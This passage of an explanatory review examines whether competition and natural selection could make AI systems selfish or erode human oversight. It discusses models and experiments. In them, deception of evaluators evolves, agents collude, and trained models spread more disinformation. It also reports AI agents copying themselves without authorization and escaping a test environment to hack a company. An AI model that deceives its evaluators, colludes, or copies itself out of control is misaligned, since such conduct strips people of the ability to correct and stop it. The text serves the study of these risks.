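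Boudry and Friederich raise a separate objection to the idea that AI systems will hide selfish aims to survive selection. A system has no reason to hide selfishness unless it is already selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For deception to arise by natural selection, each generation would have to become a little more selfish without the developers noticing and reacting. The objection is sound as a point about evolution, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a deceptive AI would still harm its victims even if natural selection hadn't caused the deception.

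### How near uncontrolled copying is

Müller and colleagues cite research in which current AI systems copied themselves without authorization. They claim that this ability makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, not that evolution produced it.

A reader of Boudry's essay raised an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such escapes show that containment can fail, but for natural selection to take over, copies would also have to keep running, differ from one another and make more copies, with nobody able to stop them.

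The two sides are closer on this question than the tone of the exchange suggests. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He doesn't think current methods are about to cause this, or that it would be the end of the world. He expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI systems help hunt down feral ones.

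Decades of success against computer viruses don't show how well defenders would do against programs that adapt on their own, because defenders have mostly faced programs that people wrote and updated by hand. Some viruses change their own code, but Boudry and Friederich list most of them as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because they copy themselves without any source of variation.

Boudry also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, partly because they need them. Escaped AI systems would need people too, at least for now, to run power plants and repair data centers. If machines took over that work, this reason for restraint would disappear. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that self-copying systems would eventually divert resources that people need to survive, which would be harm through competition rather than parasitism. Boudry acknowledges that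 early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but expects domesticated AI to be a stronger opponent for feral AI than those animals were for humans.

In the original *PNAS* paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have limited those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had identified all of those routes.

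He is right about the virus's long history, but that may not be very reassuring. A virus has to evolve its abilities, whereas developers can build an AI system that is already good at writing software and finding weaknesses in computers. A system that escaped with those skills would need far less evolution to become a problem.

Neither side says what evidence would show that AI had moved from one scenario to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think regulators will struggle to apply it without measurable thresholds. One possible measure is how many generations of copies a system has produced without anyone's approval.

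### How much precaution to take

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

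Boudry replies that avoiding a technology can also do harm. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel air pollution, and he criticizes the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, since COVID caused far more of them. He takes seriously a narrower precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts, for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible. But he doubts whether AI experts are the right people to judge those risks, because he thinks many of them wrongly assume that machines will have drives like ours.

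Müller and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than the principle they quote supports. The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, which does not mean ignoring costs and planning only for the worst case. They also cite Hendrycks's similar view to support their alarm, but his agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their work were independent, because part of their argument draws on his paper.

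The principle matters less for the one measure that both sides support, a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents. Few people have a good use for such agents, so a ban would do little harm even if the danger is small. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want complete central control over the copying of AI systems. That would probably end the free sharing of models, which many researchers and companies rely on, so the proposal needs much better evidence that uncontrolled evolution is close.

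## Models and experiments on selection among AI systems

The dispute over whether AI systems will turn selfish has relied mostly on comparisons with dogs, viruses and web browsers. In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen objected to this kind of argument in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on the blog Marginal Revolution. Biology and economics have many formal models of evolution and competition, and he asked why Hendrycks, who by Cowen's account put the chance of doom above 80%, hadn't built one.

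Cowen wanted any model of selection among AI systems to include two assumptions. The first is that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, as when users preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants any more than they want ruthless employees. The second is that people can tie an AI system's rewards to its results, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in systems that shirk.

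### A tree of possible programs

Harris's 2026 model describes AI systems that design their own successors. It can include Cowen's assumption about pleasing people, but not the one about contracts. One genetic mutation can undo another, but AI systems that redesign themselves are very unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore represents evolution as a tree. The tree starts from one program, branches to every program that the first might design, then to every program those might design, and never leads back to an earlier point.

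The amount of each program in the next generation is:

$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

- $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$.
- $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that program $m$, if it designs a successor, designs program $n$.
- $f_m$ is the fitness of program $m$, meaning the computing resources that people give to its successors.

People control $f$ but not $Q$. A company can give more computing power to the successors of a program that does well on coding tests, but what the program designs depends on how it works.

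A program's long-term success depends on its lineage exponent, which is roughly how many times its descendants multiply per generation in the long run:

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty}Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

Here $Z_n(s)$ is the total amount of descendants after $s$ generations, starting from one unit of program $n$. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, one unit of the first program has produced 3 units of descendants, and one unit of the second has produced 1,024. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2. People rewarded the first program more at the start, but its descendants are now a tiny share of the total because it designed worse successors.

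### When fitness rises

Average fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, selection has no fitter programs to favor and average fitness can fall toward zero. In standard biological theory, average fitness cannot fall this way without mutation, but self-designing AI could change enormously in one generation.

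Programs' ability to preserve their fitness in their successors helps, but it may not be enough to keep average fitness stable. Suppose every program has at least a 10% chance of designing a successor as fit as itself, perhaps by proposing an exact copy. Harris proves that the population's long-run growth factor is then at least 10% of the highest fitness any program can reach. If that maximum is 10, the guaranteed growth factor is only 1, and average fitness may rise and fall forever, because an exact copy can still design something worse in the next generation.

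Average fitness is certain to approach its maximum under two stronger conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which is equally fit and produces only copies of itself. If the minimum chance is 10% and the maximum fitness is 10, the unlocked population can multiply by at most 9 per generation, because at least a tenth of its successors are locked. Locked copies of the best programs multiply by almost 10, so they eventually take over.

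The theorem therefore describes a population that has almost stopped redesigning itself. Developers could meet the locking condition by keeping old versions running unchanged, but not if they always replace a model with its successor. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very unfit programs can keep appearing even with locking.

High fitness doesn't guarantee safety either. Harris shows that if the expected benefit to people changes smoothly with fitness and has no extreme values, the average benefit settles at the level expected of the fittest programs. But even a tiny remaining share of bad programs might be too large if one of them could cause a catastrophe.

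### When deceiving people pays

Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs:

$$f=f_C+f_D$$

If programs inherit capability and deception independently, and the conditions for reaching maximum fitness hold, selection drives both traits to their highest reachable values. For example, if capability adds at most 6 to fitness and deception at most 4, only a program with the most of both reaches a fitness of 10.

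In this model, people always decide which programs get computing power, so deception can evolve even under the kind of control that Boudry and Friederich compare to dog breeding. However, this result follows almost directly from the assumption that deception always adds to fitness. Boudry expects deception to lower fitness, because companies retrain AI systems that they catch deceiving people. The model can't show which assumption is more realistic.

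Harris suggests that automated tests could remove the advantage of fooling human judges, although programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

The model leaves out much of what Hendrycks and his critics disagree about. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances, combine their code or adjust to what people do, and people never change how they allocate computing power. It has no rival companies, so it can't test the claim that competition leaves developers little choice. It also has no groups of AI systems, so selection between groups can't occur. Harris calls the conclusions provisional.

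### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something close to Harris's assumption that deception brings an advantage. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, used only the winning messages. The other, text feedback, also taught the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false claims.

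The table shows some of the results. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%.

| Task | Model and method | Gain | Problem | Share of messages before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
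| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract is misleading because it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, although the first result comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

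The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

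This is ordinary training toward a target rather than selection among copies. The model learned from its own messages, and a company with no rivals could train one the same way. El and Zou didn't measure human oversight, but they encountered one example of it when OpenAI's training service rejected their election data. They found no comparable restrictions on training for sales or social media.

### Learning from experience and from other agents

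AI agents can also change their behavior without anyone retraining or copying them. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025, revised February 2026), Han, Xiong and colleagues gave agents a record of earlier choices and rewards before each new decision.

In one test, an agent could solve math problems with a coding tool for 0.7 units or by reasoning alone for 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers had trained one version of Qwen3-4B to use the tool, and at first it used it on 57% of hard problems. After five rounds of easy problems, it used the tool on only 17% of hard ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%.

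On each hard problem, the agent saved about 0.2 units on tools but lost about 0.7 units in rewards. Its behavior therefore resembles the seabird's mistake, with success on easy problems as the misleading cue.

In another test, eight agents chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's money grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. When success required four colluders, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. After each round, the agents saw everyone's choices and the results. Collusion increased over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but fell when success required six or eight, often to almost zero.

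The effects of training didn't always wear off. In a bargaining game, agents trained to stick to their assigned side rarely departed from it over six rounds, while untrained agents departed from theirs more and more often.

These agents learned from their own rewards and from one another, but none reproduced or went out of business. The tests show that good behavior at release may not last, but not that selection would remove it. They also didn't measure whether people could notice the change or stop it.

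### Copying the winners in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) provides a clear case of selection among copies. The researchers put twenty agents in a market for arithmetic. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

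One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. The other did not penalize mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. For comparison, the researchers ran a version with no money, in which two randomly chosen agents left each round and the new prompts were copies of random survivors' prompts.

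| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The agents didn't know the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned this. Prompts with lines like "Double-check your calculations" spread in one market, and prompts like "You are a silent calculator" spread in the other. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast their design with a study by Ying and colleagues, in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and won more work by misrepresenting their abilities.

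Accuracy also rose under random replacement, though not by a statistically significant amount. Rewording may tend to make prompts more thorough, which could explain part of the improvement in the market with fines. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because it went against that tendency.

Accuracy fell in the market that charged for tokens because the charge made it more expensive to work through a problem, even though nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. Human oversight could decline in the same way. If asking a person for approval takes time and customers pay for speed, agents that ask less often could spread without anyone deciding against oversight. The agents in this experiment could not ask a person for approval, but a version that let them do so could test Hendrycks's claim about oversight quite directly.

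But few markets pay as much for wrong answers as for right ones. The market that fined mistakes produced agents that served their customers well, roughly as Cowen expected. Which outcome is more likely in practice depends on how often customers can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Cooperation over generations

Earlier work examined whether selection would make agents cooperate. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an experiment with models that are now long out of date. Twelve agents took turns giving money to a partner, who received double the amount. The same two agents never met again, so agents could benefit from giving only through reputation. Donors saw how much their partner had given in the previous round, and a little about the partner's earlier partners. After each game, the richest half survived, and six new agents wrote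 their strategies after reading the survivors' advice.

Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little and GPT-4o agents became less generous. The Claude agents became more generous in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away at least half of its money on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

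Vallinder and Hughes also tried letting donors pay to reduce a partner's money. Claude agents almost never used this option but ended up richer when they had it. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

The experiment combines selection among agents with learning from the survivors. The instructions told agents that the best-performing half would survive, so these agents, unlike those in the arithmetic market, could plan for selection. The experiment had no comparison without selection, and new Claude agents may simply tend to be more generous than the agents that advised them. No person supervised the agents, so the results are not evidence about oversight.

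Later models have also tended to cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. It simulated the evolution of the models' strategies and found a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

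### Groups of competing agents

The results are bleaker in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people who each chose an AI model and told it to be either selfish or collective-minded. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and each had written hundreds of strategies in advance. After every few games, people compared earnings with another person chosen at random and were somewhat more likely to copy that person's choices if that person had earned more.

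The agents played three games in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, the shared pot doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone gained if at least half the group contributed. The third game, with a shared resource, worked much like the fishing lake. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| Game | Collective-minded, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective-minded, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
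|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why small groups did better in the public goods and shared resource games. By chance, the agents in a group of four are sometimes all collective-minded, which almost never happens in a group of 64. When it does happen, the group earns so much that others copy its members.

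Group selection can't be the whole explanation. When groups form at random, about a quarter of the variation lies between groups of four, and only about a sixty-fourth between groups of 64. Under the rule used for human cultures, contributing in groups of four would spread only if the group gained more than four times what the contributor gave up. In the public goods game, the group gained only twice what the contributor gave up. Reciprocity may explain the rest, because many of the strategies cooperated only if enough others had done so in the previous round. In a group of four, one selfish agent can quickly end everyone's cooperation and end up worse off as a result.

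This is selection among copied choices, although the copying took place only in simulation. Willis and colleagues assume that people can't approve each of an agent's actions and can supervise it only through its general instructions. They didn't test how well such supervision works.

Whom the agents compete with also matters. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents with 40 units each contributed to a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept. Suppose the risk is 90%. If all six give their fair share of 20, each keeps 20. If one gives only 10 while the others still give 20, the pool falls short, and that agent keeps 3 units on average while the others keep 2. The agent that held back does better than the rest of its group but far worse than agents in a group that reached the target.

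Huynh and colleagues measured how much five models earned in mixed groups, then calculated which ones would spread if agents copied higher earners. With one group of six, selection favored the model that contributed least, and the group failed more often. With 30 agents randomly mixed into groups, selection favored a model that gave exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. The larger population also changes which groups form, so the comparison doesn't isolate selection between groups. But the result fits the fishing example, in which restraint spreads only when there is more than one village.

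The models may also have cooperated more by default than as a strategy. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. The study involved no human oversight.

Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment that compares the two levels of selection more directly. Agents' prompts ended up producing selfish play when selection acted on individual agents, but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

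Cooperation among AI agents isn't always good for people. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents that work for different firms and collude to fix prices. If Hendrycks is right that all-AI groups will eventually outdo mixed ones, selection between groups could make AI systems more helpful to each other without making them more helpful to people.

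## Where the two arguments match and where they differ

Both arguments hold that competition can spread a practice that helps the competitor and harms a much wider group. Several authors connect the two. Szathmáry co-wrote both the paper on the Anthropocene and the paper on evolvable AI. However, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the AI paper compares AI systems with bacteria, pests and livestock, not with rival societies.

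Hendrycks uses culture as a precedent, arguing that ideas can spread even when they destroy the people who hold them. He cites Nazism, which led millions of Germans to their deaths. He also compares the effect of competition on AI systems with its effect in fierce markets, where a company can succeed while polluting its surroundings. This comparison is close to the environmental argument that Waring and colleagues published a year later.

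The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn draws the broadest parallel in his 2024 book *The Darwinian Trap*. He uses "Darwinian demons" to mean pressures that reward what helps one competitor but harms the whole, and applies the term to environmental damage, nuclear weapons and AI. These dangers share such pressures, but it doesn't follow that the same remedy would work for all of them.

Treating human oversight as a form of restraint, like fishing less, is an inference from the two theories and isn't taken from the papers themselves. The same is true of the calculations below.

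### The parts of each argument

The argument about AI comes in two versions, because selection could act on the organizations that use AI or on the AI systems themselves.

| | Societies and the environment | Organizations that use AI | AI systems themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Ways of extracting and managing resources | How carefully people check AI's work | Code, training and instructions |
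| What is inherited | Customs, laws and technology | Routines, software and staff training | Code, designs and data |
| What counts as success | Growth, survival, conquest, imitation | Profit, military strength, imitation | Number of copies and successors |
| Competing units | Nations and companies | AI developers, and the firms and armies that use AI | Models and agents |
| Level above them | Humanity, on one planet | An industry or country, then humanity | The organizations that run them, then humanity |
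| Speed | Years for a law, centuries for a state | Months to years | Months now, perhaps minutes if systems copied themselves |
| Who selects | Enemies, migrants, customers and imitators | Customers, investors, regulators and enemies | Developers and users, or nobody if systems escape control |
| What makes reversal hard | Large populations that depend on extraction | Lost skills, and rivals that carry on | Copies that nobody can recall |

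The first two columns match most closely. A country that burns less coal and a firm that pays people to check its AI both bear a cost that their rivals avoid. How closely the two cases match depends on who benefits.

### When oversight benefits everyone

The fishing example can also describe two countries, each with 100 firms that use AI. In North, 80 firms pay people to check the AI's work, and in South 20 do. A firm's fitness is the number of firms that later copy its way of working. It starts at 10, and checking lowers it by 1. Checking also prevents accidents, which raises every firm's fitness by 5 times the share of firms in its country that check.

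In the original example, only the share of firms that check in a firm's own country mattered. Now suppose the accidents would harm both countries equally, so that the overall share of 50% matters. Every firm in both countries then gains 2.5. Firms that check have a fitness of 11.5 and the others have 12.5.

North's average fitness is now lower than South's, at 11.7 against 12.3. North's share of careful firms is 0.3 above average and its fitness is 0.3 below, and the reverse is true of South. The covariance is therefore −0.09, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 12 gives −0.0075. Within each country careless firms still outdo careful ones, which contributes another −0.0133.

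| Who gets the benefit of checking | Between countries | Within countries | Share of firms that check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firm's own country | +0.0300 | −0.0133 | 51.7% |
| Half stays at home, half goes to everyone | +0.0113 | −0.0133 | 49.8% |
| Everyone equally | −0.0075 | −0.0133 | 47.9% |

The result in the bottom row is the same as for a single merged village. Two countries still compete, but the border no longer affects who benefits from oversight, so only their costs set careful firms apart. This resembles the population structure problem, in which global rules can't spread through competition because Earth has no rival. In this example, competition between countries can also work against a globally useful practice.

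A national law doesn't solve this problem on its own. Suppose North requires every firm to check its AI and South requires nothing. If the benefits stay in North, its firms have a fitness of 14 and South's have 10, so the share of firms that check rises from 50% to 58.3%. If the benefits reach both countries, North's firms have 11.5 and South's have 12.5, so the share falls to 47.9%.

With these payoffs, competition between countries favors oversight once more than a fifth of its benefit stays within the country. For oversight to spread overall despite its losses within countries, more than five ninths must stay there. The exact fractions depend on invented numbers, but keeping more of the benefit within the country would favor oversight with other numbers too.

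So who benefits from oversight depends on which accidents it prevents. A bank that catches its AI making bad loans protects mainly itself, and a country that checks the AI in its power grid protects mainly its own citizens. A developer that stops its AI from helping someone create a contagious disease protects people everywhere. Environmental rules vary in the same way. Removing soot from a power station's smoke helps the people who live nearby, while removing carbon dioxide helps the whole world about equally.

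A check that a developer runs for its own reasons can also protect everyone else. For example, a developer that tests whether its AI deceives customers may find a fault that would have been far more dangerous in a later system. Developers lack this incentive to run checks that guard only against a rare worldwide disaster, and competition is most likely to eliminate those checks.

### Whom competition gives groups a reason to protect

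Competition between human groups often strengthened cooperation within them. In the environmental argument, this competition damages the environment that groups share, but it still gives each group a reason to look after members whose work the group needs.

Competition between AI companies should also favor cooperation within each company, but only among those who do the work. If people no longer do the work, they also lose the protection that this cooperation gave them.

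As long as companies depend on their staff, cooperation could help or harm oversight. Engineers who trust their managers may report a fault sooner, but a united company can also release a risky product faster.

### A few developers who can plan

The world has many nations and companies, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI. Their small number affects what each company can achieve and how well a theory of selection fits.

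When everyone shares the benefit and there are 200 equal firms, a firm that starts checking raises the share of firms that check by half a percentage point and gets back only 0.025 for a cost of 1. With four firms, it raises the share by 25 points and gets back 1.25, so checking is worth the cost even if no other firm does it. This holds for any number of firms below five.

However, the firm's rivals also gain 1.25 and pay nothing, so a careless firm still finishes 1 ahead of a careful one. If firms copy whoever is most successful, oversight disappears. If each firm instead chooses what leaves it best off, all four keep oversight. A firm that cares mainly about beating its rivals again has a reason to drop it. Foresight therefore helps most when there are few developers and they care more about good results than about winning.

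In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Richerson, Boyd and Charles Efferson examine foresight and separate blind selection from what they call agentic forces, in which people invent, compare and choose. Polynesian voyagers may have improved their boats by blind selection, because crews in bad boats drowned and the survivors passed on better designs. Someone who tries two designs and keeps the faster one is using an agentic force. War involves both, because leaders choose to fight but don't control who wins.

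They think an earlier framework by Waring and colleagues pays too little attention to this distinction. In their view, policy is largely an attempt to use collective choice to avoid the harm that blind selection would do. Governments founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after world wars, and these institutions had some success. Earth has no rival planets to compete against, so people have to rely on collective choice to solve global problems.

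Foresight can encourage restraint, but it can also speed up a race. Richerson and colleagues warn about both blind selection and planning that serves narrow or short-term goals. For example, an AI company that expects its rivals to cut their safety checks may cut its own first.

Their simple model of politics helps explain when collective choice succeeds. Some people propose a new rule, others defend the old one, and each person's vote counts in proportion to their power. Opinion may change gradually, but the rule changes suddenly once its supporters have more power than its opponents, as happened with gay marriage. On climate change, polls suggest that most citizens want action, but the fossil fuel industry and its supporters still have enough power to block most of it.

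Applied to AI, the model suggests that public worry alone won't protect oversight. It also gives a reason to act early, because if governments and businesses come to depend on AI companies, those companies' votes will count for more.

### Deliberate design and speed

Engineers decide how to change an AI system, whereas genetic mutations are random. In this respect, AI is more like human culture than like genetic evolution. Richerson and colleagues point out that people's inventions are also better than random guesses, which is one reason culture can change so fast.

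Methods of overseeing AI can be tested far more than rules for managing the planet. A developer can add a rule that an agent must ask before spending money, then try it on a thousand copies. A climate treaty can't be tested this way because there is only one Earth. AI oversight should therefore improve faster, at least for failures that show up in tests. But firms won't necessarily pay for better methods. Even if engineers make oversight cheaper, careless firms keep their advantage as long as it costs something and the benefit goes to everyone.

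The speed of AI evolution depends on whether people have to approve each change. Hendrycks assumes they don't when he imagines systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or even billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. At present a new generation of models takes months. That is still faster than most legislation, so a law written for one generation may take effect when companies are already using a later one.

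Faster generations can also help. A company can replace a faulty model within months, while much of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will stay in the air for centuries. This helps only if people survive the mistake and can switch the old model off.

Firms copy one another much faster than countries rise or fall. Even where oversight makes a country stronger, firms could therefore abandon it long before countries that neglected it suffered. The benefit to the country would then matter mainly because governments could foresee it and act.

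How fast AI systems work is separate from how fast they evolve. Hendrycks estimates that computer hardware could let an AI think a million times as fast as a person, so one second for us would be like 11 days for it. This estimate compares hardware and doesn't measure any current model. But the faster a system works, the more an organization loses by waiting for a person's approval. If a firm lost 2 instead of 1 by checking in the example, oversight would decline overall even if all its benefits stayed at home.

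### AI as a trait or as a population

AI can be part of how a human group works, as an irrigation system is, or it can be a population of its own. Which of these it is affects what selection is likely to favor.

Suppose an AI accountant's mistakes bankrupt ten of its client firms every year, but its sellers find twenty new clients. Selection among firms works against using it because its users fail more often, but it still succeeds among AI accountants because the number of copies grows. If people treat AI only as a trait of firms, they may expect competition to remove a harmful system that is spreading.

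For now, AI is mostly a trait of human groups. People supply its hardware and decide which systems to copy, a form of control that Boudry and Friederich compare to domestication. When a firm drops its checks today, the firm's gain usually explains the decision better than any gain to the AI system. That would change if systems could find their own hardware and copy themselves without permission.

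### People and AI as one evolutionary individual

A rival theory treats people and AI as partners that could merge into a single unit of selection. It starts from the idea that an outside structure can make a group behave like an organism before the group has evolved a way to reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023).

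He illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. His colleagues put equal amounts of both into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grew faster, took over every community within 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mix, which looked yellow, both strains survived. Selection between communities had overcome selection within them, but only because people outside the communities kept enforcing the rule.

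Rainey doubts that human societies will become individuals in this way. A beehive produces new hives that resemble it, whereas one society replacing another is more like gray squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. He disagrees with Waring and Wood, who think people may be merging into cultural superorganisms.

He finds a merger with AI far more likely. If a law gave every child an AI device and required parents to copy the contents of their own devices onto it, families would pass on pairs of people and AI systems. If some pairs had more children than others, selection could act on the pair, and the person and the AI system might come to depend more on each other.

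Rainey and Michael Hochberg developed the idea in 2025. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they imagine people providing reproduction and energy while AI serves as the center of information. They see early signs of this in people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, takes them to suggest that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of culture and AI.

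Businesses may be the most plausible place for this to begin. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that firms compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place and hire new people around it, creating something like an offspring firm. Markets would favor the combinations of AI and workers that were copied most reliably, and firms would tend to keep the workers who followed the AI's routines.

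Franchises already do some of this without AI. A restaurant chain copies its recipes, manuals and training into each new branch, and people still run the company. AI could make the copying more complete, but that alone wouldn't put AI in charge of the company.

Rainey warns about what can happen to the parts of a new individual. Complex cells began when two microbes joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey sees nothing in evolutionary theory that guarantees people would keep control just because they created AI. Hochberg is calmer, and points out that many past transitions reduced the autonomy of the parts but produced more complex and stable wholes. But people could still lose the ability to correct and stop AI within a stable whole.

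Szathmáry warns of a major transition in which AI replaces or at least dominates people, whereas Rainey and Hochberg describe one in which people remain an essential part.

Critics of earlier claims about human superorganisms also give reasons to doubt a merger. Nejad Kourki argues that people can become deeply dependent on one another without their society being able to reproduce. The same objection applies to dependence on AI. Rainey largely accepts this objection for AI systems that shape society without being inherited, and says these remain mostly outside full evolutionary individuality.

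Nejad Kourki also cites McShea's point that the parts of a new individual usually become simpler, and that there is little sign of this in people. Someone who relies on AI may lose a skill, but can usually relearn it more easily than a mitochondrion can recover its lost genes.

Even a genuine evolutionary individual might not have one mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) argues that frequent use of AI isn't enough to make a person and an AI one mind. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system remains an outside aid. Shi would look for memories that the person and the AI maintain together, that each can correct, and that guide many kinds of thought. No existing system has shown memories of this kind.

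The rival theories predict different changes inside successful firms. If Hendrycks is right, firms that use the most AI should eventually need hardly any people, whereas if Rainey is right, they should still need people but give them less say over what the AI does. Counting jobs would not reveal the second change, so researchers would also have to record how often employees overrule the AI and whether their decisions stand.

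## Ways to change what competition rewards

Competition works against human oversight when careful firms pay for checks that careless rivals skip. Remedies can reduce the disadvantage of restraint for members of a group, take away the advantage of groups that don't restrain themselves, limit which AI systems can spread, or move decisions to a level that covers everyone at risk. Many proposals do more than one of these.

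### Lowering the cost of restraint within a group

The best evidence comes from communities that share a resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that local people managed themselves, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that successful communities tended to share eight features, now known as design principles:

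- Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
- Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offenses.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the community's right to organize itself.
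- In larger systems, small groups handle local matters within larger groups.

Some of these arrangements make monitoring take very little effort. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along by one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took another boat's spot would soon be caught by its crew when they arrived to fish. This reduces the problem that punishment merely shifts the burden of restraint to those who punish.

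Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for the principles. But most of the evidence consists of case studies, and communities that follow the principles may also be more trusting or have an easier resource to manage.

In 2013 David Sloan Wilson, Ostrom and Cox used multilevel selection to explain the principles. The principles make it hard for members to gain at the group's expense, so members do well mainly when the group does. Wilson and his colleagues think the principles should also work between groups, with villages, firms or countries as the members. There is less evidence for this. The communities in Ostrom's main cases had at most about 15,000 people, and countries have no outside authority that can reliably penalize them.

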